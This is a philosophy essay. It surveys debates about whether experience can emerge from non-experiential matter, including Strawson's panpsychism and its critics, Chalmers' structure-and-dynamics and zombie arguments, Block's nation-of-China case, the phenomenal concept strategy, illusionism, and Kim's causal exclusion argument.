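Emergentists like to compare experience with liquidity, and Strawson thinks the comparison shows what is missing from their account of experience. The shape, size, mass, charge, position and motion of molecules explain why water is liquid, and its liquidity is a fact of the same sort. Strawson also considers a thin layer of oil that forms hexagonal cells of moving fluid when heated evenly from below, a pattern explained by surface tension, viscosity and the other forces on the molecules. Both explanations use a single family of concepts, which he calls conceptually homogeneous. An explanation of experience from non-experiential matter would have to use concepts from outside that family, and he can find no successful explanation that does so.

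Strawson has noticed a real difference between the cases. It is less clear what follows from it, because the family is one of concepts and the demand concerns natures. One thing can fall under concepts from two families. If a sensation consists in nerve activity, a person may know it both by having it and by reading about that activity, and the two ways of thinking about it will have little in common. Some physicalists say that this entirely explains why emergence seems impossible. According to Leopold Stubenberg's *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*, a review of the volume that collected the paper and the commentaries, Peter Carruthers and Elizabeth Schechter discuss this answer in their commentary, and Sam Coleman discusses it in his, but nobody in the volume develops it in detail.

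Strawson replied in *Panpsychism?* (2006) that these physicalists pay too much attention to concepts. People know what pain is like by having it, before they form any concept of it, and having it acquaints them with its nature. If that acquaintance were complete, anyone in pain could tell whether pain could consist of non-experiential parts. But Strawson says it is only partial. He has to, because on his view a human experience consists of a great many tiny experiences that nobody notices. If part of the nature of experience is hidden from us, a critic can propose that its connection with non-experiential matter is hidden too.

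### Extension from unextended points

Strawson looks for a case of emergence as momentous as the emergence of experience from the non-experiential, which physicalists believe in. He imagines a thinker, modelled loosely on the eighteenth-century scientist Roger Boscovich, who holds that all ultimates are mathematical points with no size, and that collections of them in the right relations make up things that really are extended. Strawson calls this absurd, because a concrete thing cannot exist at a point where there is no room for it. He thinks the physicalists' view is just as absurd.

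Strawson imagines the objection that many physicists believe something very like this. He replies that the physicists' points are not really unextended. A particle with a field around it affects what happens at a distance, so it takes up space in the relevant sense. As far as he knows, every particle in the standard model is associated with a field.

Geometry better illustrates how extended things can consist of unextended ones. A line one metre long consists of points that have no length. The distances between the points determine its length, not their number, since a two-metre line has exactly as many. Anyone who knows those distances can work out the line's length, and nothing is left unexplained. Strawson could fairly reply that distance is already a spatial notion, so this explanation, like that of liquidity, stays within one family of concepts.

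That reply leads to his second version, in which things that are not in space at all make up space. This is a closer parallel to experience, and Strawson is less confident here. He admits that he knows almost nothing about the matter and that some people may regard the Big Bang as such a case. Elsewhere in the paper, he notes that physicists have serious reasons to doubt that spacetime is fundamental. He still rejects the idea, based on what he calls an argument from the viscera.

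Strawson adds that if space could emerge from the non-spatial after all, this would show only that space was not a good analogy for experience. He would thus discard the analogy if it counted against him, so it can't be evidence for his view, though it may help readers feel the view's force.

### Does experience have to emerge at all?

Few commentators attacked the premise that experience is real. Georges Rey did, and Strawson replied, as he always had, that nothing is more certain than experience and that asking for a proof from someone else's starting point begs the question.

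The premise that everything concrete is physical drew more criticism. Strawson explains the word "physical" by pointing at tables, chairs and experiences and saying that it covers whatever general kind of thing these are. Colin McGinn objected that Strawson might as well call ocean waves spiritual. Fiona Macpherson argued that his view is really property dualism, which holds that one kind of substance has two irreducibly different kinds of property. In his reply, Strawson gave up the word "physical" and spoke of the experiential and the non-experiential instead. He denied that he was a property dualist because he sees no real distinction between an object and its properties, so two basic kinds of property would require two kinds of substance. He concedes that most people find this view of objects very strange at first.

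Losing the word does little harm to the argument, which was conditional from the start. It concerns what physicalists must accept. A dualist can avoid the conclusion by denying the premise, and Stubenberg suspects that dualists may appreciate Strawson's work the most.

Macpherson and McGinn raised a more serious difficulty about ultimates. Macpherson asked why the experience of seeing red must emerge from other properties, when it might be a fundamental property that attaches to certain bundles of other properties and so produces creatures with experience. McGinn similarly suggested that experience could be as basic as space and time and become attached to brains when they are complex enough.

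Both suggestions conflict with what Coleman named smallism, the view that facts about the smallest things determine all the others. Strawson replied that he was entitled to assume smallism because the physicalists he was addressing assume it too. That is a fair answer to them, but it does not refute someone who responds to his argument by giving up smallism, which may well seem a smaller sacrifice than accepting that electrons have experience. Anyone who gives up smallism still has to explain why a working brain has experience and a stone or a brain under deep anaesthesia does not. Unless they can find the reason in the parts and their laws, they will need a law that simply specifies when experience appears.

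### Jackson's basic laws

In his commentary, Frank Jackson suggested that a physicalist need not claim that experience emerges in Strawson's sense. She can hold that fundamental laws of nature run from certain complex arrangements of non-conscious things to consciousness. Stubenberg wonders whether this is just brute emergence under another name, since calling the laws fundamental means that there is nothing further to say about how consciousness arises.

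Strawson replied only briefly. He wrote that he shares Jackson's dislike of radical emergence but could not tell what Jackson meant by "consciousness" or by an arrangement "generating" it. His original paper gives a fuller answer to the proposal that ultimates produce experience as something distinct from themselves, rather than constituting it. If everything concrete is physical, he argues, that experience would be new physical stuff, and mass or energy would appear from nowhere whenever an animal felt something. Conservation laws forbid this. The argument works against a law that creates a new substance, but it works against a law that gives an existing brain a new property only if one also accepts Strawson's view that objects and their properties are not really distinct.

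Some of Strawson's other commitments make basic laws easier to accept. In his reply he holds that the laws of physics are part of what makes physical things what they are, and that a thing's causal powers are part of its nature. If so, and if Jackson's laws hold, then it is part of matter's nature to yield experience when arranged in a certain way. Something in the base would then account for experience, as Strawson demands.

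Strawson discusses a similar idea under the name "proto-experiential", which is that ultimates have no experience but are intrinsically suited to making up experiences in the right circumstances, just as water molecules are not liquid but are suited to making up a liquid. He asks how anything wholly non-experiential could be suited in this way. He answers that it could not, or very nearly, and notes in the same sentence that this is "the unargued intuition again".

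So he has not shown that Jackson's laws are incoherent, but they are still brute, for the same reason that the imagined law about the adder's itch is.

### Ignorance about matter

David Rosenthal and Peter Simons thought that Strawson had mistaken a gap in present knowledge for an impossibility. Rosenthal pointed out that nobody yet knows the laws that govern conscious experience, so nobody should expect to see how it could emerge from the workings of neurons. Once people know those laws, its emergence may seem no stranger than that of liquidity. Simons called it presumptuous to conclude that there is no natural emergence just because we cannot currently see how it would work. Catherine Wilson found the same objection among the seventeenth-century replies to Descartes' *Meditations*. The writers who raised it had asked Descartes how he could know that God had not given certain bodies the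 power to think.

These objections have more force because Strawson elsewhere stresses our ignorance about matter. Following Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington, he holds that physics reveals only the abstract structure of matter. Eddington compared physical knowledge to a list of dial readings, which reveals nothing about the inner nature of what moves the pointers. Strawson infers that we have no reason to think matter could not be experiential.

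Daniel Stoljar argued that Strawson's position is inconsistent. If we are ignorant of the nature of matter, we do not know what non-experiential matter might do, so we do not know that it could never yield experience. Strawson granted that his position is inconsistent with ignorance in its strictest form, but replied, "I am not a radical Ignorantist." He accepts ignorance in general, but not about whether non-experiential matter could yield experience. He added that anyone who thinks unknown non-experiential facts might yield experience comes close to saying that a proposition might follow from its own negation.

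Stoljar's charge does not quite defeat Strawson's argument, because one can know a general truth about things of which one knows little else. For example, we know that the sum of any two even numbers is even without knowing which numbers they are. Likewise, if Strawson could show that being non-experiential makes a thing unable to yield experience, he would not need to know anything more about matter. But the claim about even numbers has a short proof, since each is a multiple of two, and Strawson offers nothing similar for his claim about matter.

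The comparison with a proposition and its negation does not fill the gap in the argument. Molecules that are not liquid can together make up water that is liquid without contradiction, because the molecules and the water are different subjects. Strawson accepts this for liquidity, and writes that one can get A from non-A for some values of A but not all. Stoljar was asking whether experience is one of the exceptions.

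### Matter that is relations all the way down

William Lycan questioned whether matter has a hidden nature at all. He suggested that a subatomic particle may be nothing more than its relations to other things. If so, matter has no inner nature that could be experiential, and something in Strawson's argument must be wrong. Lycan also holds that experiential properties are themselves relational. If he is right, an experience might require only a set of relations among non-experiential things.

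William Seager examined the issue at greatest length. He formulated the principle that intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of its relations to anything else, determine all extrinsic ones. If this principle is true and physics reveals only relations, then matter must have intrinsic properties that physics leaves out. Those who think matter consists only of the relations known to science reject the principle, and Stubenberg reports Seager's view that Strawson's argument fails without it. Seager ended with six difficulties for the view that matter is purely relational, and Strawson endorsed his case against that view.

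Bruentrup illustrates one such difficulty with an example from the philosopher John Haugeland. A rook in chess is whatever moves as rooks do, but those moves make sense only within the game, which is itself defined by its pieces and their moves. This circularity is harmless because something that is more than a role in chess, such as a piece of wood, can serve as the rook. If every part of the physical world were defined only by its role, as a rook is, there would be nothing to fill those roles.

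He also uses an argument that the mathematician Max Newman published in 1928. Suppose all we knew about three objects was that some relation orders them as first, second and third. For any three objects, some set of ordered pairs does this, so we would know only that there are three objects. The same holds for more complicated structures. Physicists must therefore know more than purely formal structure, and there seems to be more to the world than such structure.

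Lycan can answer that the relations he has in mind are causal. A clever choice of ordered pairs cannot make it true that one particle repels another, so Newman's argument does not apply to a world of causal relations, although the worry about the rook may remain. Rosenthal thought that mass, spin and charge already give physicists more than structure. Strawson answered that we know the inner nature of these properties no better than we know that of space.

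Even if matter must have an inner nature, that nature need not be experiential. An emergentist can accept all of Seager's and Newman's arguments against purely relational matter and add that the inner nature of an electron is unknown and non-experiential. Strawson can exclude this possibility only by returning to the premise that nothing non-experiential could account for experience.

### The premise that carries the argument

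Strawson's argument depends almost entirely on that premise. According to Strawson, Simons thought that the argument succeeds once one grants the case against radical emergence. McGinn noted, and Strawson agreed, that physicalism does not entail panpsychism without this case and without the assumption that all matter is fundamentally alike. The demand for a ground in the base rules out brute emergence, but a physicalist can meet it by supposing that matter has an unknown nature suited to producing experience. Only the claim that non-experiential matter can never produce experience rules out this reply.

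Strawson admits that he cannot prove this claim. At the end of the original paper, he says he has nothing more to say to anyone who questions it. In the reply, he describes his case as the exercise of an intuition, declines to defend it further, and observes that the other side can use many of his arguments against him. Philip Goff did this when he objected that the emergence of human experience from the experiences of particles would be just as unintelligible.

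Strawson also claims indirect support from simplicity. He argues that we all know some matter has experience, because we have brains, and that we have no evidence that other matter lacks it, because physics does not describe the inner nature of matter. Eddington thought it rather silly to suppose that the matter physics measures is of a kind inconsistent with thought and then to wonder where thought comes from. This argument does not depend on the intuition, and it gives a physicalist some reason to take panpsychism seriously. But it could show at most that panpsychism is probable, and it generalises from a very unusual sample. Brains differ from nearly all other matter in how their parts interact, and anyone who thinks that experience depends on organisation will say that this difference is why brains have it.

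A functionalist who identifies experience with a functional state rejects the premise, since non-experiential parts in the right arrangement would then supply everything that experience is. Strawson regards any such identification as a denial that experience exists, because he thinks nobody can specify the nature of experience in wholly non-experiential terms. Lycan objected that this claim is highly contentious and does not follow from the meanings of the words. Strawson replied that a claim can be contentious and still be true by meaning. He thought it at least as secure as the claim that one cannot fully reveal to a person what colour experience is like without giving them some. A functionalist can accept the claim about colour and still deny that it settles what colour experience is, since having an experience is different from describing it correctly.

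## Identifying experience with organisation

Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, argues for a claim close to Strawson's last premise, about what anyone could deduce from a physical description of the world. The argument has three premises:

1. A physical description specifies only structure and dynamics.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics.
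3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.

It follows that nobody could deduce a truth about experience from a physical description, however complete.

Structure covers where things are in space and time and the values of their physical quantities, such as mass and charge. Dynamics covers how these change. A functional description also describes structure and dynamics, but in less detail, since it lists states and which states lead to which. So if the argument is sound, a full functional description of a person also leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be that person.

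Physics is unfinished, but Chalmers doubts that new theories will help explain experience. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced only new structures and new laws for how they change. He makes an exception for the idea that matter has an inner nature that physics leaves out, and treats that idea as a separate position.

In support of the second premise, he points out that even the surprising deductions in science have led to conclusions about structure and behaviour. A deduction needs what he calls a conceptual hook, something in the concept of the derived thing that the description can satisfy. A biologist can derive that a cell is alive because being alive consists in growing, reproducing and so on.

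Chalmers objects to explaining experience in two steps, by first using organisation to explain how brains represent things and then treating experience as a kind of representation. He argues that "representation" changes its meaning between the steps. If representing a tomato means responding to it suitably, organisation explains the response, but the response does not explain the experience. If it means having an experience as of a tomato, organisation has not explained it.

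Experiences have a structure of their own. Orange is more like red than like blue, and someone might hope to derive this pattern from the workings of the visual system. Chalmers replies that the similarities hold between particular feels, and that a person could know the whole pattern without knowing what any of the colours looks like. Frank Jackson's Mary, an all-knowing colour scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, could draw an accurate chart of the similarities and still not know what it is like to see red.

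Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers found a technical flaw in the argument. Chalmers later defined spatial terms by their role in causing spatial experiences, so some truths he counts as structural already imply something about experience. Roelofs replies in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that a small change to the premise avoids the problem.

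The third premise is more vulnerable. Anyone who thinks that "pain" means a state with a certain causal role will reject it, because on that view pain is a matter of dynamics. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion concerns only what people can deduce, so a functionalist can accept it and still say that pain is a functional state.

### The nation of China

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block describes a system that has the organisation of a human mind but seems to have no experience. He first imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. Lights in the head show what the sensory nerves are doing, and buttons work the motor nerves. A card on the wall shows a letter for the current state in a machine table that describes you. Each man has a single task. One, for example, waits until the card reads "G" and light 17 is on, then presses button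 191 and changes the card to "M".

Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, then about a billion. Each citizen has a two-way radio, and satellites display the letters where everyone can see them. For one hour, the citizens run an artificial body just as your brain runs yours.

An hour is long enough because organisation depends on what a system would do as well as what it does. An adder that only receives zeros is still an adder, since it would give a carry if both inputs were on. Similarly, the nation has your organisation during that hour if it would have responded as you would to any input. Block also dismisses the worry that the nation would be too slow. He argues that we could meet intelligent beings so slow that we would need time-lapse photography to talk to them, and they would need slowed-down films to make sense of us.

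If pain is a state in the machine table, the nation is in pain whenever it is in that state. Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt about whether the nation feels anything. If it does not, it can be in the state without being in pain, so pain is not that state. He calls this the Absent Qualia Argument. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.)

We can know how the citizens are organised and still wonder whether the nation feels pain, which is enough for the case to illustrate the structure and dynamics argument. But the case refutes functionalism only if the nation actually feels nothing. Someone could agree that the question is open and still believe that a psychophysical law gives the nation experiences.

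Block admits that intuition is a poor guide here. In *The China Brain*, an abridged version of the paper, he remarks that no physical mechanism seems a plausible seat of experience, "least of all a brain". He treats brains differently because we have brains and know that we have experience. He adds that the engineers designed the nation to mimic us. When its body screams, the design best explains the scream, so the scream is not evidence of pain.

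The point about mimicry removes a reason to believe that the nation has experience without giving us a reason to believe that it has none. Knowing that some brains have experience does not tell us which feature of brains is responsible. A functionalist will say that our own case is also an example of something with our organisation having experience. Block concludes only that functionalists bear the burden of proof, which is about as much as the intuition can support.

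Putnam's third clause would exclude the nation, because it contains parts that can feel pain. Block considers the clause ad hoc and gives a counterexample. Suppose people much smaller than electrons fly tiny spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. You settle in their part of the universe, eat food made of these ships, and after a few years are made mostly of them. Your synapses work as before, and Block sees no reason why you should feel any less pain. If he is right, having conscious parts does not stop a whole from being conscious.

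Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland also objected to the size of the nation, which they calculated would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. The number is so large because a machine table needs entries for every total state of the system, and a hundred million on-off units already have about that many joint states. Nobody can picture so many people, so intuitions about such a nation are unreliable. But if each person did the work of a single neuron instead of a single table entry, the nation would need only about ten times the world's present population, since the human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons.

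*Four Challenges to Functionalism* concedes that the case is unrealistic, partly because the citizens would get bored and careless. But it says that the case is intelligible, and that almost any variety of functionalism is false if the nation lacks mental states like ours.

### Why an identity may need no explanation

The reductive functionalist applies Putnam's reply to the case of the nation of China. On this view, being in pain is being in the functional state, so when the nation is in that state it is in pain, and the citizens' signals don't have to produce the pain as a further effect.

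David Papineau defends this kind of reply for materialists in general. He observes that people who call themselves materialists often say that brain processes "give rise to" experience. Fire gives rise to smoke, and we can ask how, but H2O does not give rise to water, because it is water. Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, concludes that anyone who talks about the brain this way still thinks of experience as something additional.

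A cause and its effect are two things, and the cause could have occurred without the effect. The current in a wire lights a lamp, but a broken filament would have prevented it, so it makes sense to ask why the lamp lit. An identity involves only one thing. Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. One can ask why he used two names, or how anyone found out, but not why Twain was Clemens, since he could not have been anyone else. Papineau infers that identities need no explanation.

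His usual example is the identity of pain with the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever brain state goes with pain. But he allows that pain might instead be the higher-order state of being in some state that bodily damage causes and that in turn causes avoidance. On this functionalist version, C-fibre firing realises pain in humans because it plays that causal role.

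If such an identity is true, the connection between organisation and experience is not brute. The experience must be there whenever the organisation is, without a further law to link them. But this reply does not by itself favour functionalism. Someone who identifies pain with a particular brain state can give the same reply, and can add that the nation of China feels nothing because it has no neurons in the right place. In humans the functional state and the brain state occur together, so we cannot tell which of them is pain by observing that pain accompanies both.

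### What water has and pain may lack

Chalmers accepts that people discover many identities by experiment. He objects that these identities follow from the rest of what we know about the world, while the identity of pain with a functional state does not. Given a complete physical description, one could reason about water as follows:

1. Water is the clear liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes.
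2. H2O is the clear liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes.
3. So water is H2O.

The first line comes from our concept of water and the second from its physical description. *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* sets out the same pattern for mental states. If analysis of the concept shows that a mental state is whatever has a certain causal role, and experiments show that a brain state has that role, then the mental state is the brain state.

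One can deduce pain from organisation, as one deduces liquidity from molecules, only if the concept of pain is the concept of a causal role. Analytic functionalists say that it is, and if they are right, the bruteness disappears. Most materialists now think that we conceive of pain by how it feels, and that someone could understand the word "pain" without knowing pain's usual causes and effects. They must then accept an identity between pain and organisation that nobody can deduce from the physical facts. Chalmers calls this identity epistemically primitive, and says that elsewhere only the basic laws of nature are like this. In his view, it has all the marks of a basic law, and materialists call it an identity to save materialism.

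One answer is that we cannot deduce the identity of water with H2O either. Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that no analysis of the concept of water is good enough to support the deduction. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied that the deduction does not require an explicit analysis, since a person may be able to recognise water in any fully described situation without being able to define it. As Polger notes, Chalmers takes the impossibility of such a reduction for conscious states to show that physicalism is false. If water cannot be reduced in this way either, the lack of such a reduction can hardly count against physicalism about pain.

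In one of Papineau's simpler examples, nobody could deduce from the physical facts that today is Tuesday, because "today" points to a day rather than describing one. Yet nobody feels that this leaves a mystery about today. He also argues that deducing an identity would explain nothing that accepting it on ordinary evidence leaves unexplained. Why the identity holds needs no explanation, and we can explain what pain does without the deduction. If pain is C-fibre firing, and C-fibre firing causes avoidance, that explains why pain causes avoidance, however we came to believe the identity.

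This seems right about explanation, but it leaves a problem about evidence. Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, points out that it makes no sense to suppose that water is a separate substance that merely accompanies H2O. Once chemists know how H2O behaves, there is nothing left for that substance to be. But it does make sense to suppose that pain merely accompanies a brain state. The same observations therefore fit both an identity and a psychophysical law, so a functionalist has to choose the identity on other grounds, such as simplicity. Papineau relies mainly on causal closure, since he thinks that without the identity, experiences could not have the physical effects they plainly have.

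Another of Chalmers's arguments starts from what we imagine when we imagine that an identity is false. Saul Kripke showed that "water is H2O" is necessary even though people had to discover it. We can still imagine the clear liquid in the lakes turning out to be some other compound, XYZ. There could be a world with such a liquid, and our only mistake would be to call it water. Joseph Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* makes a similar point about heat. Someone who claims to imagine heat without moving molecules is imagining something else that affects our senses as heat does.

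This kind of redescription fails for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. Chalmers finds coherent a world that is physically identical to ours but has no experience. Philosophers call its inhabitants "zombies". We cannot say that we really imagined a world where people have experiences and described it badly. Chalmers allows that we might have misdescribed the world's matter, if its hidden inner nature accounts for experience. Otherwise, a materialist must say that no possible world corresponds to what we imagined. *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem* describes this as a much stronger kind of necessity than Kripke's examples involve. A materialist who accepts it needs to explain why experience should be the exception.

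### The phenomenal concept strategy

Many materialists look for the explanation in our concepts. A phenomenal concept is a way of thinking about an experience in terms of what it is like. The phenomenal concept strategy, which Stoljar named, says that something peculiar about these concepts makes experience seem to be more than brain activity, although it is not. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, breaks the strategy into three claims:

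1. Human beings have concepts with a certain special feature.
2. The feature explains why we find a gap between physical facts and experience.
3. We can explain in physical terms how human beings come to have the feature.

Brian Loar proposed that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. A hiker might recognise a type of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany, and be surprised to learn that it is the species in her textbook. Other philosophers compare phenomenal concepts with words like "now". A person could know when every event in the world's history happens and still not know what time it is.

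On Balog's account, which is similar to one of Papineau's, an experience is part of the concept we use to think about it. When I attend to an itch and think about it as "this feeling", the itch is part of the thought, roughly as a quoted word is part of a sentence. The concept refers to the itch because it contains the itch, and it includes no description of what itches do. I therefore couldn't learn that the concept applies from any information about how the brain works, even if the itch is a process in the brain. Balog infers that we would find a gap even in a wholly physical world.

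Chalmers replies with a dilemma. It assumes that we can coherently imagine zombies, which supporters of the strategy usually grant. For any special feature they propose, either we can also imagine physical duplicates of ourselves that lack it, or we cannot. If we can, the physical facts do not explain why we have the feature, and there is a new gap between the brain and our concepts. If we cannot, zombies have the feature too. But zombies do not know what we know about experience, so the feature cannot explain our knowledge.

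Chalmers illustrates the second possibility with a zombie version of Mary, who leaves her black-and-white room and sees a tomato. She learns to sort red things from green ones, and can think "I am in this state now". But she does not learn what it is like to see red, because seeing red is not like anything for her. The original Mary does learn this, so something must account for the difference. Chalmers also imagines zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in more than a functional sense. A materialist who uses the phenomenal concept strategy thinks that people in our world who say yes are right, but zombies who say yes would seem to be wrong.

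Balog accepts both damaging results of the dilemma. If we describe phenomenal concepts in physical terms, we can explain how brains come to have them, but not how we know about experience. If we describe them as containing experiences, they explain our knowledge, but physical facts no longer explain them. She argues that this is the same gap again, and that we should expect it if we can think of one physical fact in two very different ways. She thinks the considerations available without experiment are evenly balanced, so neither side has to give up its view, and she does not claim to have refuted the dualist.

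Chalmers says that a strategy of this kind no longer supports materialism. The strategy was originally meant to explain in physical terms why we find an explanatory gap. A materialist who leaves that explanation incomplete needs some other reason to believe that the gap does not reflect a gap in nature, and such a reason would make the strategy unnecessary. Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, defend the strategy against the dilemma. Murillo-Lara (2023), in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, objects that Chalmers is wrong about why zombies cannot share our knowledge.

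The dilemma depends on how much the special feature has to explain. Zombies would write the same books about consciousness as we do and report the same puzzlement. A physical account of their concepts could explain those reports, and the same account would explain ours. It could not explain why our reports are true, since their truth depends on our having experiences. Chalmers holds that the truth of our beliefs also needs explaining, but a materialist who wants only to explain why the gap seems so wide does not have to explain it.

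The strategy does not remove the bruteness. Balog's version replaces the unexplained connection between brain and experience with an unexplained connection between the brain and concepts that contain experience. If both connections are identities, neither needs an explanation, but that is because they are identities, not because of the strategy. The strategy helps by explaining why the identities would look false even if they were true.

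Papineau proposed one of these accounts of phenomenal concepts, but in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) he calls it highly implausible that the conceptual gap is what troubles people. He believes that everyone, including materialists, has a persistent intuition that mind and brain are two things. Nobody who knows that Cicero was Tully finds it even initially possible for Cicero to exist without Tully. But materialists do find zombies initially possible, and he infers that they do not fully believe their own theory.

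Papineau traces the intuition partly to a fallacy. When I think about the experience of seeing red, I often picture something red, but when I think about activity in the visual cortex, I do not. The second thought contains no instance of the experience, so it seems to leave the experience out. But a thought can refer to something without containing an instance of it. Pär Sundström objected that the phrase "John's most salient current experience" does not call up a red image either, yet nobody denies that it could refer to an experience of red. Papineau suggests that people may tacitly supply the image there, and says that experiments are needed to settle the question.

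He also denies that the intuition is evidence for dualism. If experiences are non-physical and physics is causally closed, they cannot cause anyone's belief in dualism, so people would believe it just as readily if it were false. This argument does not apply to a dualist who rejects causal closure.

### Illusionism

Papineau thinks people are wrong to see a gap but right to think they have experiences. Illusionists go further and say that experience, as philosophers describe it, is itself an illusion. Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of this approach, and Keith Frankish gave it its current name in 2016. Illusionists accept that people see, suffer, and report their inner states, but deny that these states have a felt quality beyond what they do. They hold that introspection misrepresents brain processes as having such a quality.

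A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. We need to explain why it looks bent, not find a force that bends it. Illusionists likewise try to explain why people judge that their states have special felt qualities. Dennett proposed a method for collecting the evidence, which he called heterophenomenology. The investigator records what people say about their experiences without assuming that it is true, as an anthropologist might record what villagers say about a forest god. The theory then has to explain why people say these things.

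Such an explanation would stay within structure and dynamics, so there would be no brute emergence. It would also settle the case of the nation of China. The nation would judge that it was in pain for the same reasons you do, and there would be no further question about whether it really felt anything. But illusionists avoid brute emergence by denying that what the critics wanted explained exists. Chalmers thinks that analytic functionalism does this too. An analytic functionalist says that we are conscious and defines the word functionally, while someone who denies consciousness reserves the word for something more. Both believe that we have the functional capacities and nothing further, so Chalmers regards their disagreement as verbal.

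Strawson replies that seeming to have an experience is already having one. A stick can look bent without being bent, because its look and its shape are different things. But if your hand seems to hurt, in the sense that you feel the hurt, then there is pain, even if nothing is wrong with the hand.

The illusionist can answer that "seem" has another sense, in which something seems true to someone if she is inclined to judge that it is. It can seem to her that the bank is open on Sunday without anything feeling a particular way. Illusionists say that experiences seem to have felt qualities only in this sense, because of how the brain represents its own states and what it leads people to say. So the rejoinder defeats anyone who admits that experiences seem real in the felt sense, but a consistent illusionist does not admit this. Strawson will think that this answer leaves out the plainest fact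 there is, an objection that the illusionist will think assumes its conclusion.

Illusionists therefore need an argument that does not assume their conclusion, and Chalmers thinks such arguments are surprisingly hard to find. Dennett, for example, relied on the comparison with vitalism. Chalmers replies that the vitalists doubted that physics could explain growth and reproduction, but accepted that these were the things to be explained. Broad, a vitalist himself, held that being alive just means behaving in certain ways.

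A better argument starts from the causes of our beliefs. Suppose scientists could fully explain in physical terms why people believe they have experiences, without mentioning experience. People would then hold the belief whether or not it was true, so it would seem to lack support. Chalmers grants that such an explanation might remove any reason to attribute experience to others based on what they say. He denies that it would remove each person's reason to believe in their own experience, because he thinks that reason is like an observation rather than an inference from what people say. An illusionist has to say that this apparent observation is mistaken, even when someone has just burnt their hand.

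## Organisation and the powers of its realiser

Even if pain is a functional state, critics can still question whether functional states do anything, on the grounds that organisation has no causal power beyond that of its realiser. Defenders often reply, correctly, that organised things do a great deal that their parts cannot, but critics can accept this without giving up their objection.

### Parts, wholes and realisers

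A heap of bicycle parts cannot carry anyone to work, but the same parts can once a mechanic fits them together. The bicycle therefore has a power that no part has on its own. This is consistent with the laws of physics, since each link of the chain pulls the next as it would in any other machine.

The dispute is about whether a bicycle's organisation adds any causal powers to those of the bicycle itself. The bicycle is the realiser, and it includes the way its parts fit together. Its organisation is the pattern in which those parts push and pull on one another, which can be the same whether they are steel or carbon fibre. Critics say that the organisation adds nothing to a complete list of what this particular bicycle can do. Pointing out that a brain can do things its neurons could not do separately does not answer them, because the realiser is the whole brain, including the connections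 between its neurons.

Jaegwon Kim, the best-known advocate of the causal objection, agreed that wholes have powers their parts lack. He called a property micro-based if having it consists in dividing completely into non-overlapping parts a₁, …, aₙ, where a₁ has property P₁, a₂ has P₂ and so on, and the parts stand in relation R. Examples are being a water molecule and a table's having a mass of ten kilograms. None of the table's parts has that mass, so none of them could affect a bathroom scale as the table does.

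In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim attributes to emergentists the thought that the properties of complex systems in some sense "transcend" those of their parts. This is unobjectionable if it means only that a whole can have properties its parts lack, as a table has a mass that none of its parts has.

Kim used micro-based properties to answer the objection that his argument proves too much. If a mental property loses its causal powers to the brain state that realises it, then the brain state might lose its powers to chemistry, and chemistry to atomic physics. Block argued that if there is no lowest level, causal powers would drain away altogether. Kim replied that a functional property and its realiser compete to cause the same effects because they belong to the same object, whereas a table's mass and an atom's mass belong to different objects and so do not compete.

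*Kim's toppling house of cards* discusses an objection by Paul Noordhof, who argued that the properties and relations of a table's parts, taken together, seem to pre-empt the table's mass just as Kim thinks brain states pre-empt mental ones. If so, Kim's argument threatens the causal power of the table's mass as much as that of a mental state such as thirst. Kim can answer that having that mass just is having parts with those properties and relations, so there is no second property to pre-empt.

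McGivern (2008) doubts that every higher-level property is micro-based. His examples come from multi-scale analysis, in which a physicist separates a system's quick changes from its slow ones. For a pendulum, these might be the individual swings and the gradual decrease in their size. McGivern argues that such explanations require revising standard assumptions about causal competition. They may well show that the slow change is a separate thing to explain, but the pendulum, with all its parts and the air around it, still causes everything that happens.

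### Inheritance and exclusion

A functional property is second-order, meaning that to have it is to have some other property that plays a certain role. According to Kim's causal inheritance principle, if something has a functional property F on a given occasion because it has a realising property H, then that instance of F has the same causal powers as that instance of H, or a subset of them. In 1992 Kim described the powers only as "identical", and he added the possibility of a subset in 1998.

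Campbell and Bickhard, in *Physicalism, Emergence and Downward Causation*, illustrate the idea with the sleeping pill Seconal. The pill has the property of dormitivity, meaning that it puts people to sleep. Its chemistry realises this property, and the chemistry alone causes the sleep. Another drug with quite different chemistry can also be dormitive, but this does not give dormitivity any influence of its own.

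Kim's exclusion argument extends this conclusion to mental properties. Suppose that thirst (M), realised by brain state P, causes a desire for water (M\*), realised by brain state P\*.

1. M causes M\*.
2. M\* occurs because P\* occurs, so M can cause M\* only by causing P\*.
3. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so P\* has one. Plausibly, this cause is P.
4. M and P are different properties.
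5. Except in rare cases, an effect does not have two separate sufficient causes at the same time.
6. So P causes P\*, and M does not.

It follows that M does not cause M\* either, which contradicts the first line. The fourth premise rests on multiple realisability, since other creatures might be thirsty without being in state P. The fifth allows for cases like two stones hitting a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, but it would be incredible if this kind of thing happened every time a thirsty person reached for a glass.

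Kim introduces the second premise by suggesting a tension between explaining the desire by the thirst and explaining it by P\*. Block thinks that a non-reductive materialist, who takes mental states to be physically realised but distinct from physical states, should see no tension. On this view, the thirst causes the desire, P\* realises it, and the two explanations are connected because the physical state that realises the thirst causes P\*. Block adds that Kim's argument depends mainly on closure and the premise against double causation, not on the tension.

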